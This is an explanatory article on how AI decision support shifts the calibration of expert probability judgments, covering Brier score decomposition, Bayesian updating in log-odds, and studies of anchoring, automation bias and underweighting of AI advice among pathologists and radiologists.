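# How AI decision support changes the calibration of expert probability judgments

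## How probability judgments are scored and how advice should change them

Doctors, forecasters and intelligence analysts often express their beliefs as probabilities, and many now see an AI system's estimate before they commit to their own. For example, a radiologist might look at a chest X-ray and think there is a 20% chance that the patient has a certain disease, then see that an AI system puts the chance at 60% based on the same image. Researchers ask how the radiologist's estimate changes, and in particular whether it moves further toward 60% than the information behind that number warrants, an error psychologists call anchoring. They also ask how certain the radiologist becomes, whether that certainty matches how often the radiologist is right, and what happens to the radiologist's judgment once the AI is no longer available.

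A single case rarely shows whether a probability judgment was good, because a patient with a 20% chance of disease may still have it. Researchers therefore score many judgments together.

### Calibration, resolution and over-extremity

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Among all the patients to whom a well-calibrated radiologist gives a 20% chance of disease, one in five has it. Calibration alone does not make a judgment useful. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, a doctor who gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but these judgments don't help identify who has it. They lack resolution, which measures how well a person's probabilities separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it does not.

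The most common form of miscalibration in people is over-extremity, which means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their accuracy justifies. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, for example, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked 300 US adults, recruited online and new to the task, for the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. Before they saw any AI output, their answers were on the correct side of 50% about 69% of the time, yet almost half of their probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%.

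Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that a statistician can correct calibration after the fact but cannot improve resolution this way. If an agency knows that events its analysts rate at 90% happen 70% of the time, it can read "90%" as 70%. But if the analysts gave the same number to likely and unlikely events, changing the number won't distinguish them. So if AI advice damages an expert's calibration, it can in principle be corrected, provided someone keeps records of the expert's judgments and the outcomes.

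### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score is appealing partly because it rewards honesty. If a person believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which simplifies to p(1−p) + (q−p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this feature "strictly proper", and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that any departure from one's best estimate makes the expected score worse. Other natural-looking rules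 lack this feature. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes paying a weather forecaster in proportion to the probability they placed on whatever then happens. The forecaster does best by announcing 100% whenever rain seems likelier than not, so the payment alone would produce over-extreme forecasts.

Experimenters who pay for accuracy tend to base the payment on squared error. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists and offered some of them a chance to win a $120 bonus. The smaller a radiologist's squared error, the more likely they were to win. Hegeman and colleagues did the same with a $4 bonus for online participants.

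The algebra above also shows how to take the score apart. Collect all the cases in which an expert said q, and let o be the fraction of them in which the event happened. The average score in that group is (q−o)² + o(1−o). Averaged over every group, the first piece is the expert's calibration error. The second is the variation in outcomes that remains inside the groups, and this equals the total variation in outcomes minus the variation between one group and another. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out the derivation in these same two steps. The result is:

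Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability the expert stated and how often the event happened, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's event frequency and the overall base rate b, and a high value is good. Uncertainty equals b(1−b), which peaks at 0.25 when the event happens half the time. It reflects how hard the cases are, not the expert's skill.

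An example shows why it matters to separate reliability from resolution in the Brier score. An expert says 90% on ten cases, of which seven come true, and 10% on another ten, of which three come true. The base rate is 50%. In each group, the forecast is 0.2 away from the observed frequency, so reliability is 0.2², or 0.04. The observed frequency is also 0.2 away from the base rate, so resolution is 0.04 too. The two terms cancel, leaving a Brier score of 0.25. Now the expert works with an AI on a longer run of similar cases, says 99% or 1% every time, and is right 75% of the time.

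| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 90% and 10% | 99% and 1% |
| How often the event happened | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.058 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The Brier score improves while calibration worsens. The AI has helped the expert tell the cases apart, but the expert's certainty has grown more than their accuracy, widening the gap between the two from 20 to 24 percentage points. A researcher who reported only the Brier score would record a small improvement, even though a physician who acted on the "99%" might skip a confirming test that "75%" would have prompted.

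*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each component is a difference between two scores. Reliability is how much worse the expert scored than if they had stated the observed frequencies, and resolution is how much better stating those frequencies would score than always stating the base rate. Had the aided expert said 75% and 25%, the score would have been about 0.188. The expert's overly extreme judgments cancelled nearly all of the improvement that the AI made possible. A useful forecaster needs more resolution than reliability. The unaided expert's were equal, so that expert did even worse than the aided one and no better than someone who answers "50%" to everything.

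Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that analysts usually have to round forecasts into a limited number of bins before they can compute the parts of the score, and that the resulting estimates are biased. For example, a perfectly calibrated expert who says 90% on ten cases will see seven or fewer come true about 7% of the time by chance. Because the formula squares every gap, chance gaps in either direction add to the apparent error. People also like round numbers, so a bin that ends at 20% can gain or lose many answers depending on which side includes the boundary. Hegeman and colleagues computed their figures both ways and averaged them. Merkle and Hartman add that if two forecasters have the same overall score, neither can be better on both calibration and resolution. Advice that leaves the Brier score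 unchanged may therefore still have improved one and worsened the other.

### How far advice should move a probability

Scores measure only how good the final probability is. Judging the move from 20% toward 60% also requires knowing where a perfect reasoner would have ended up, and Bayes' rule gives that answer. The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In log-odds, 50% is 0, 20% is about −1.39 and 60% is about +0.41.

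The radiologist's 20% and the AI's 60% are not pure evidence, however. Each already includes the base rate, the share of such patients who have the disease, and simply adding them would count it twice. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, make this point about combining experts in general: every forecast gives some weight to what everyone knew beforehand, and the combination needs that weight only once. For two well-calibrated sources whose evidence is independent, given whether the patient is ill, the rule is:

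combined log-odds = own log-odds + AI log-odds − base-rate log-odds

How far the radiologist should move from 20% after seeing the AI's 60% depends heavily on the base rate. If half of such patients have the disease, the 20% is fairly strong evidence against it and the 60% is weak evidence for it, and the combined probability is 27%. If one in five has it, the radiologist's reading of the image adds nothing to the base rate, so the radiologist should adopt the AI's 60%. If only one in ten has it, both readings are evidence for disease, and the combined probability is 77%, higher than either estimate.

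The rule also assumes that the AI's number is well calibrated. If the AI is over-extreme, and its "60%" comes true only half the time, the radiologist should use 50% in the calculation. The abstract of *Calibration and the Expert Problem* goes further and suggests that nobody can usefully define an expert's calibration without referring to the person who receives the advice. Even if one doesn't accept that claim, an adviser's probability is a piece of data, and its value depends on what the listener knows about the adviser's track record.

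Independence is the harder condition to meet. Neyman gives the example of a patient who takes several tests for one disease. If test B tends to give a false alarm whenever test A does, a patient who treats them as separate evidence will update too much. The radiologist and the AI are in a similar position, since both use the same X-ray. Suppose the base rate is 50% and each gives a probability of 60%. The combined probability is 69% if they relied on entirely different evidence, but it stays at 60% if they both reacted to the same faint shadow in the same way, because that is only one piece of evidence. The more their evidence overlaps, the less the AI's estimate adds to the radiologist's. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) measures this effect by calculating how many independent sources would be as informative as a given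 set of dependent ones, which is a smaller number.

The radiologist should ask how much more often the AI would give a probability of 60% for sick patients than for healthy ones, among images that gave the radiologist the same impression as this one. This is hard to judge by intuition, and Agarwal and colleagues base their model of how radiologists update on the ways people can get it wrong. Dependent signals can also complement each other, and Neyman mentions tests that detect different sub-types of a disease as an example. An AI that is good at reading the images radiologists find confusing might deserve more weight than its overall accuracy suggests.

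Log-odds can also be used to measure over-extremity. Hegeman and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the actual log-odds from the log-odds of the novices' stated probabilities. A slope of 1 means no over-extremity, and a slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme. Before the novices had any contact with the AI, the average slope was about 0.28. At that slope, when a novice gave a 90% probability that a cell was a blast, it was one roughly two times in three.

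### Probabilities, confidence and intervals

In some studies of AI advice, people estimate the probability of an event, such as a patient having a disease. In others, they answer a question and then state their confidence in the answer. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, people judge whether the Suez or the Panama Canal is longer, then state the probability that they chose correctly. Researchers often call this probability self-confidence, to distinguish it from AI confidence, the probability that an AI system displays for its own answer.

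Advice can raise the probability an expert gives for an event while lowering the expert's confidence in their answer. A radiologist who puts the probability of disease at 20% would answer "no disease" with 80% confidence. If the AI's advice raises that probability to 60%, the answer becomes "disease" and confidence falls to 60%.

A third format applies to quantities. A forecaster asked for next year's inflation rate may give a range and claim to be 90% sure that it will contain the true figure. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call excessive certainty of this kind overprecision, and report that people's 90% intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time. They distinguish it from overestimation, which is thinking one has performed better than one has. The two errors coincide in two-option questions like the one about the canals, because being too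 sure of an answer also means overrating one's performance on it. Intervals separate the two errors, so they are useful for testing whether advice narrows people's uncertainty more than it should.

Many experiments record only a yes/no decision, which reveals much less than a probability. If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should order a follow-up whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20%. Advice that moved this doctor from 25% to 60% would not change the decision, while advice that moved the doctor from 19% to 21% would reverse it. Agarwal and colleagues collected both probabilities and decisions. Their radiologists set a probability on a slider, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers had divided the slider into six ranges with labels common in radiology reports, such as "very unlikely" for 10% to 30% and "possible"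 for 50% to 70%.

### How researchers measure the effect of advice

In the most direct design, experts make a judgment, see the advice, and then judge the same case again. This shows how far each person moves on each case, which makes it the natural choice for studying anchoring. However, the advice is not the only influence on the second judgment. A radiologist who looks at an image again may notice something new even without AI advice, and one who has just written down "20%" may be reluctant to change it.

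Randomly assigning people to two groups, one with AI and one without, removes both problems, since nobody states an estimate before seeing the advice. But radiologists differ greatly in skill, so a comparison between groups needs many of them to detect anything but a large effect. It also cannot show what a particular radiologist would have said about a given image without help.

Researchers try to avoid this problem with repeat reading, in which the same person judges the same case with and without AI. The gap between the two readings is meant to be long enough for the person to forget the first, and the comparison relies on their having done so.

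Because of these trade-offs and the cost of radiologists' time, Agarwal and colleagues ran three designs. In the first, each radiologist read four sets of fifteen patients, each set under a different condition, and never saw a patient twice. The four conditions were with and without AI predictions, each with and without the patient's clinical history. In the second, staff radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read sixty patients under all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap between sessions appears to have been long enough, because the radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. In the third, radiologists read fifty patients without AI and then again with it, so memory of the AI's predictions could not affect the unaided readings.

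The choice of study design can shift the results, though perhaps not by much. *What's the control in studies measuring the effect of computer-aided detection* compares unaided readings taken just before the computer's output appeared with unaided readings from a separate session. Three radiologists looked for lung nodules on 200 patients' chest X-rays, and 19 observers looked for polyps on 100 patients' colon scans. Unaided readers did slightly better when they were about to see the computer's output, so a study that compares readings before and after the output appears may slightly understate the benefit of assistance. The paper measures detection accuracy, however, and any effect on calibration could differ in size.

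Measuring calibration also requires knowing what was true, which is easier for an election forecast than for an X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues asked a panel of five experienced chest specialists to assess every case, and counted a condition as present when the panel's average probability exceeded 50%. Their experiment therefore measured experts' calibration against the panel's opinion.

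To learn how using an AI affects people's judgments once it is gone, researchers must test people without it before and after a period of use, and compare them with others who had a different experience in between. Hegeman and colleagues had each participant judge 100 cells with the correct answer shown after each one, then 100 with an AI prediction shown after each judgment, and finally 180 with neither. Three groups saw different versions of the AI's output, so a difference between them in the final test suggests an effect of the version they saw. But every group saw some AI output, so improvement common to all three could have come from practice. The final test also took place in the same session, which lasted about an hour in all, a short time to gain or lose a skill.

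## The view that AI advice anchors experts, errors included

Some researchers expect a radiologist who sees an AI's probability estimate of 60% to settle on a probability too close to it, even when the estimate is wrong. The radiologist is still unsure when the estimate arrives, and so starts from it. The radiologist then reads the image with that estimate in mind, looks hardest at the places the AI marked, and stops once nothing seems to contradict it.

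This view draws on two older lines of research. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's estimates shift toward a number they saw beforehand, even when the number is irrelevant. Researchers studying aviation later described automation bias, which means giving a machine's advice too much weight relative to one's own evidence. A pilot might follow a wrong automated instruction, or overlook a fault because no alarm sounded. Similarly, a radiologist might recall a healthy woman for tests because an AI marked a harmless spot, or miss a cancer because the AI marked nothing.

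People who hold this view can accept that AI improves the average judgment, since an expert who copied the AI every time would improve if the AI was right more often. But hospitals rely on experts to catch the AI's mistakes, and people who hold this view worry that experts catch fewer of them once their own judgments have moved closer to the AI's.

### How far pathologists moved toward the AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this drift in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists make such estimates routinely, because genetic tests on a tumour are unreliable when the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Two weeks later the experts estimated the same images again, with an AI's percentage on the screen and coloured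 dots on the cells it had identified. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

Overall, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they worked against a timer.

The AI reduced the experts' average error, but they also made mistakes they had not made alone. One common form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the same side of 25% as the AI's estimate. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected an error, and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

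Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560 aided estimates, within the 6% to 11% range that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found in other medical fields. The 7% understates how easily wrong AI advice can sway an expert who was right, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was correct or the expert was already wrong.

The researchers also calculated how much weight the experts gave the AI. If a pathologist estimates 30% alone, sees the AI's 50% and settles on 40%, the pathologist has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model covering all the images, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice, but that moving about halfway is generally reasonable when an adviser is well-intentioned and independent, so the weight on the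 AI's figure doesn't show an error by itself.

The better evidence for the anchoring view comes from splitting the images by the quality of the advice. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own initial estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They seem to have partly recognised bad advice but were still influenced by it.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Every expert made the unaided estimates first and the AI-assisted ones two weeks later, so there is no way to tell how much the estimates would have changed on a second look without AI. A second look tends to bring a poor first estimate closer to the truth, and therefore closer to the AI's estimate wherever the AI was accurate. Some of the 38 harmful switches may also have come from experts whose estimates were near 25% and would have crossed that threshold without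 the AI.

### What time pressure changed

For half of the images in each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but they could still enter an estimate. The weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate comparison of each expert's average reliance with and without the countdown also showed an increase, which would be unlikely to arise by chance.

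Harmful switches were equally common with and without the timer, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely within both.

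Relying more on the AI when time is short may also be sensible. The timer added 1.7 points to the experts' average error when they worked alone but only 0.5 points when they had the AI, although the researchers could not rule out chance for this difference either. It is unclear how well a countdown on each image represents a working day in pathology, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

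### When the AI repeats the expert's own mistake

An AI that agrees with a mistaken expert can do harm even if the expert's answer doesn't change. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, which they call false confirmation, in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, using the same 28 experts and the same images. They selected cases in which the expert's estimate was off by more than five points both without the AI and with it. In 78 of these cases, the AI had erred in the same direction as the expert and was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, while in another 139 it was more than 15 points away.

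| | AI close to the expert's mistaken estimate | AI far from the expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers interpret the higher weight as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. This is hard to establish from the weights because, when two numbers are close together, it is difficult to tell statistically which one the expert followed. The difference in confidence is easier to interpret and more worrying, since experts who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to look again. However, the researchers did not randomise when the AI would agree, so the images on which both made the same error may simply have looked easier.

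Two other studies suggest that reassurance from an AI can discourage clinicians from reconsidering their judgments. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents, who are still training in the specialty, reread mammograms with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

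Without a timer, the pathologists stayed closer to the AI's estimate when it was closer to their own first estimate. Time pressure slightly weakened this link. The researchers suggest that hurried pathologists relied on the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

The pathologists always saw a number, but in breast screening the AI often displays nothing, and an expert may take that as a sign that the image is normal. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years of experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that outlined suspicious areas and scored each from 0 to 100. The study measured their yes/no decisions about whether to recall each woman for further tests.

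The set contained 40 cancers, and the AI failed to mark 14 of them. The median reader caught 71% of those 14 when reading alone and 39% with the AI, a drop from ten cancers to five or six.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when they read without the AI. The researchers, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), explain that readers put less effort into searching when the AI failed to highlight the correct area. They add that correct suggestions did not change how readers searched.

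This is the most direct evidence that experts search less after seeing an AI's answer, but the drop is small. It amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, while the share of these cancers that readers missed roughly doubled. Many readers may have looked directly at the cancer and dismissed it, which a count of fixations would not show.

A narrower search is not always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Whether this habit helps or hurts could depend on whether the AI marks the right place.

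The readers' response to false alarms is harder to explain by anchoring. The AI had marked something harmless on 14 mammograms of healthy women. Anchoring should have led readers to recall more of these women, but the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall when they read alone. Only two did with the AI, although it had marked three areas on her images.

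The AI's highest score for that woman was 35, and a score that low may have reassured readers. Readers may also have recalled fewer women in the second session regardless of what the AI displayed, which would explain both the missed cancers and the better handling of false alarms. The study cannot rule this out because everyone read without the AI first.

The researchers describe the work as a pilot. They deliberately included AI errors in 28 of the 60 test cases, and the readers had little experience using AI. The results therefore indicate what can happen when the AI is wrong. How often it happens in a clinic depends on how often the AI there is wrong and how well readers know its weaknesses.

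### Wrong ratings

An earlier experiment produced more dramatic figures. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong; for very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

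These drops are larger than the harm the wrong suggestions caused. They compare mammograms that came with wrong suggestions to mammograms that came with right ones, so they also include any help the right suggestions gave. The researchers also made up the suggestions instead of taking them from a working AI, so the errors may have differed from a real system's.

In 2026 a team led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They read the mammograms first without AI, then with a real AI's ratings, and finally with the ratings and a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI most. Without telling the radiologists, the team shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to make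 them wrong but still plausible.

On half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making a decision, and they followed the wrong rating 36% of the time. On the other half, they recorded their own reading first, and they abandoned a correct reading for the AI's wrong one 34% of the time. The second figure is stronger evidence of influence because the radiologists had already written down the right answer. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls reading before opening the AI's output "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring, but the similarity of the two figures suggests that it protected the radiologists very little in this experiment.

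Heatmaps appeared to help much more, with the two rates falling to 18% and 17%. However, the heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. The tampering may also have made the heatmaps unusually useful. If the team changed only the rating, the heatmap still reflected the AI's original analysis and could have looked inconsistent with the altered rating. When an AI makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap reflects the same mistake. Pesapane's commentary acknowledges that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

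### Experience as partial protection

Experienced experts generally follow wrong advice less often, but most studies find that they still follow it. In the 2023 experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still got more than half of those cases wrong. In the Milan study, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered rating 42% of the time when they saw it first, compared with 30% for the most experienced. The study had only two radiologists at each level, so that gap may reflect individual differences as much as experience.

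The pathologists with more than 15 years of experience relied on the AI less than those with under five years. The estimated difference was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). Rosbach and colleagues point out that an expert who relies on the AI less will also benefit less when it is right.

In one recent experiment, wrong AI estimates barely affected the recommendations of advanced radiology residents. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents written descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the rate at which early-stage residents recommended the right next step fell from 77% to 45%. The rate for advanced residents, who had completed specialist training in breast imaging, fell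 from 91% to 89%.

The errors in this experiment were easy to spot, which may explain the result. The wrong estimates were between 33 and 80 percentage points away from the right ones. On a five-point scale, the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. For the early-stage residents, it was 4 and 3, respectively. In the Milan study, the wrong ratings were off by only one category, and even the most experienced radiologists often followed them. Experience may therefore protect mainly against errors large enough to look strange. It seems to offer less protection when the AI displays nothing, given how many cancers the experienced British readers missed.

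### Ratings and decisions instead of probabilities

Almost none of these experiments asked experts for a probability. The pathologists estimated the percentage of cells that were cancerous, and their confidence ratings from 1 to 5 cannot be checked against how often they were right. The mammography studies recorded BI-RADS categories or decisions about what to do next. Even Atman and colleagues, who showed residents the AI's estimate as a percentage, did not ask them to give their own.

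These studies therefore cannot show whether AI advice changed the experts' calibration, because a reversed decision may reflect a large or tiny change in probability. The AI's output is often not a probability either. Pesapane warns residents that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Without knowing what probability a score implies, nobody can calculate how much it should have changed the radiologist's estimate, so following wrong advice does not by itself prove bias.

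Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, collected probabilities, though their experiment did not involve AI. They showed 27 radiologists a random percentage and said it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram contained cancer. The radiologists used a slider to give one estimate before seeing the mammogram and another after.

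The first estimates followed the random number closely, which was reasonable because the radiologists had no other information. The second estimates should have depended mainly on the image, but they had no detectable relation to it. The researchers measured how often a radiologist would give a higher probability to a mammogram with cancer than to one without; guessing would achieve 50%. In the second of two rounds, with 15 of the radiologists, the figure was 71% without the random number and 48% with it. Experienced breast specialists did no better than the others.

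An effect this strong may not be typical. The radiologists took part during a few spare minutes at a conference, and some images stayed on the screen for just a fifth of a second. Each radiologist judged only a handful of images, so the researchers had to pool everyone's answers for analysis. Their measure captures only whether the radiologists could tell cancers from normal images, which is close to resolution. They did not report how often cancer was present when a radiologist said 80%, so the effect on calibration is unknown even in this experiment.

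## The view that experts underweight AI advice and count shared evidence twice

Economists who compare experts' probabilities with those a perfect reasoner would give have found two errors that differ from the ones the anchoring view predicts. In the first, called automation neglect, experts give the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. In the second, called signal dependence neglect, experts treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap, so they count the shared part twice. A radiologist who makes both errors will usually adjust their probability too little after seeing an AI's estimate, but will sometimes adjust it when the estimate contains nothing new.

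### Radiologists who saw a better AI's predictions

The main evidence is an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists used a slider to give probabilities of chest conditions, with and without an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The 324 patients came from Stanford University's hospital records, and their histories included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The three designs, with 159, 33 and 35 radiologists, gave similar results, so the researchers pooled them. They judged every estimate against the verdict of the five chest specialists and focused on two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

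The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. It made its predictions from the X-ray image alone. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at fifty examples of its predictions, and answered questions to show they understood them.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It gave a higher probability to a patient with the condition than to one without it 85% of the time. A formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 88%, so the radiologists had some useful information that the AI lacked.

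Without AI, the radiologists' estimates differed from the AI's predictions by 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the predictions reduced that difference by about 18%, but it did not bring the estimates closer to the specialists' verdict. The average gap between the estimates and the verdict was about 23 points with or without AI, while the clinical history reduced that gap by 4%.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists' estimates improved when the AI gave a probability below 20% but got worse when it gave one between 20% and 60%. In that middle range, they also made more wrong recommendations about treatment or follow-up.

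The average gap is an imperfect measure because it rewards extreme answers, as does the payment scheme for weather forecasters that Neyman describes. If a patient's true chance of disease is 30%, a radiologist who correctly moves from 10% to 30% increases the expected gap from 34 to 42 points. Some of the apparent harm from uncertain predictions could therefore be justified caution. Caution probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the specialists' average probability instead of their yes/no verdict.

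### A formula for how the radiologists updated

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues started from Bayes' rule in log-odds:

final log-odds = AI evidence + own log-odds

Here "AI evidence" is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI is to give its prediction for a sick patient than for a healthy one, among images that gave the radiologist the same impression. Following an approach that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, the researchers then allowed people to give each part the wrong weight:

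final log-odds = b × (AI evidence) + d × (own log-odds)

For a perfect reasoner, b and d both equal 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d.

Signal dependence neglect leads a radiologist to misjudge the AI evidence itself. The radiologist judges a prediction by how often the AI gives it to sick and healthy patients in general, instead of comparing only patients whose images gave the same impression. If the AI is well calibrated, the radiologist then takes the evidence to be the AI's log-odds minus the base-rate log-odds, which would be correct if the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own impression were independent.

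In two of the designs, each radiologist judged the same patient with and without AI, so the researchers could read the radiologist's own and final log-odds off the slider, but they had to calculate the AI evidence. For the version of the formula that accounts for overlap, they trained a machine-learning program to predict the specialists' verdict from both the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided estimates. The AI evidence is the program's log-odds minus the radiologist's own log-odds. For the version that ignores overlap, they left out the radiologist's estimates and compared the program's prediction with the base rate. They also used other radiologists' estimates of the same patient to correct for random variation between readings.

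The version that does not account for overlap fitted the 11,420 pairs of estimates best. Its misfit score was 3.3, compared with 32.2 and 29.3 for two versions that do, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own evidence more than three times as much weight as the AI's. In the other versions, b was also well below d.

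The formula describes the radiologists' answers, and they may have had understandable reasons for giving them. To correct for overlap, they would need to know how the AI's predictions vary among images that look alike to them, and they could not learn that from a published accuracy figure or fifty examples. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken picture of the AI.

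### How the same move can be too small or too large

Suppose a radiologist's own estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction seems to be evidence of 4 to 1 in favour of disease. With a base rate of 15%, close to the rate in this experiment, a prediction of about 41% from a well-calibrated AI would be evidence of that strength.

If the radiologist and the AI relied on independent evidence, their log-odds of −1.39 and 1.39 add up to 0, so the correct probability is 50%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the sum is instead 0.26 × 1.39 − 0.88 × 1.39, or about −0.86, which corresponds to 30%. The radiologist has therefore moved by 10 percentage points instead of the 30 that the evidence justified.

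Now suppose the AI's prediction is based on the same faint shadow the radiologist saw and adds nothing new. The right answer is still 20%, but a radiologist who ignores the overlap still treats the prediction as 4 to 1 evidence and ends up at 30%, which is now an overreaction.

| | Right answer | Radiologist's answer under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's evidence is independent | 50% | 30% |
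| The AI adds nothing new | 20% | 30% |

A small part of the overreaction comes from d being 0.88 instead of 1. With that value, the formula would raise the radiologist's estimate from 20% to 23% even if the AI's prediction seemed to carry no evidence.

### Why double counting can do harm and underweighting alone cannot

A radiologist whose only error is underweighting the AI adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. In the example with independent evidence, a radiologist with b at 0.26 and d at 1 would move from 20% to 26%, when the right answer is 50%. The expected Brier score depends on the squared distance from the right answer, so 26% is still better than 20%. Decisions cannot get worse on average either, because if the radiologist's estimate crosses the threshold for ordering a follow-up, a perfect reasoner's estimate would have crossed it too.

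This guarantee applies to the average over many patients, since even a radiologist who reasons perfectly will sometimes follow a mistaken prediction. It also requires d to be exactly 1. Agarwal and colleagues treat their estimate of 0.88 as close enough to 1, but a radiologist with that weight shifts their probability slightly toward 50% and could do a little worse with AI than without it.

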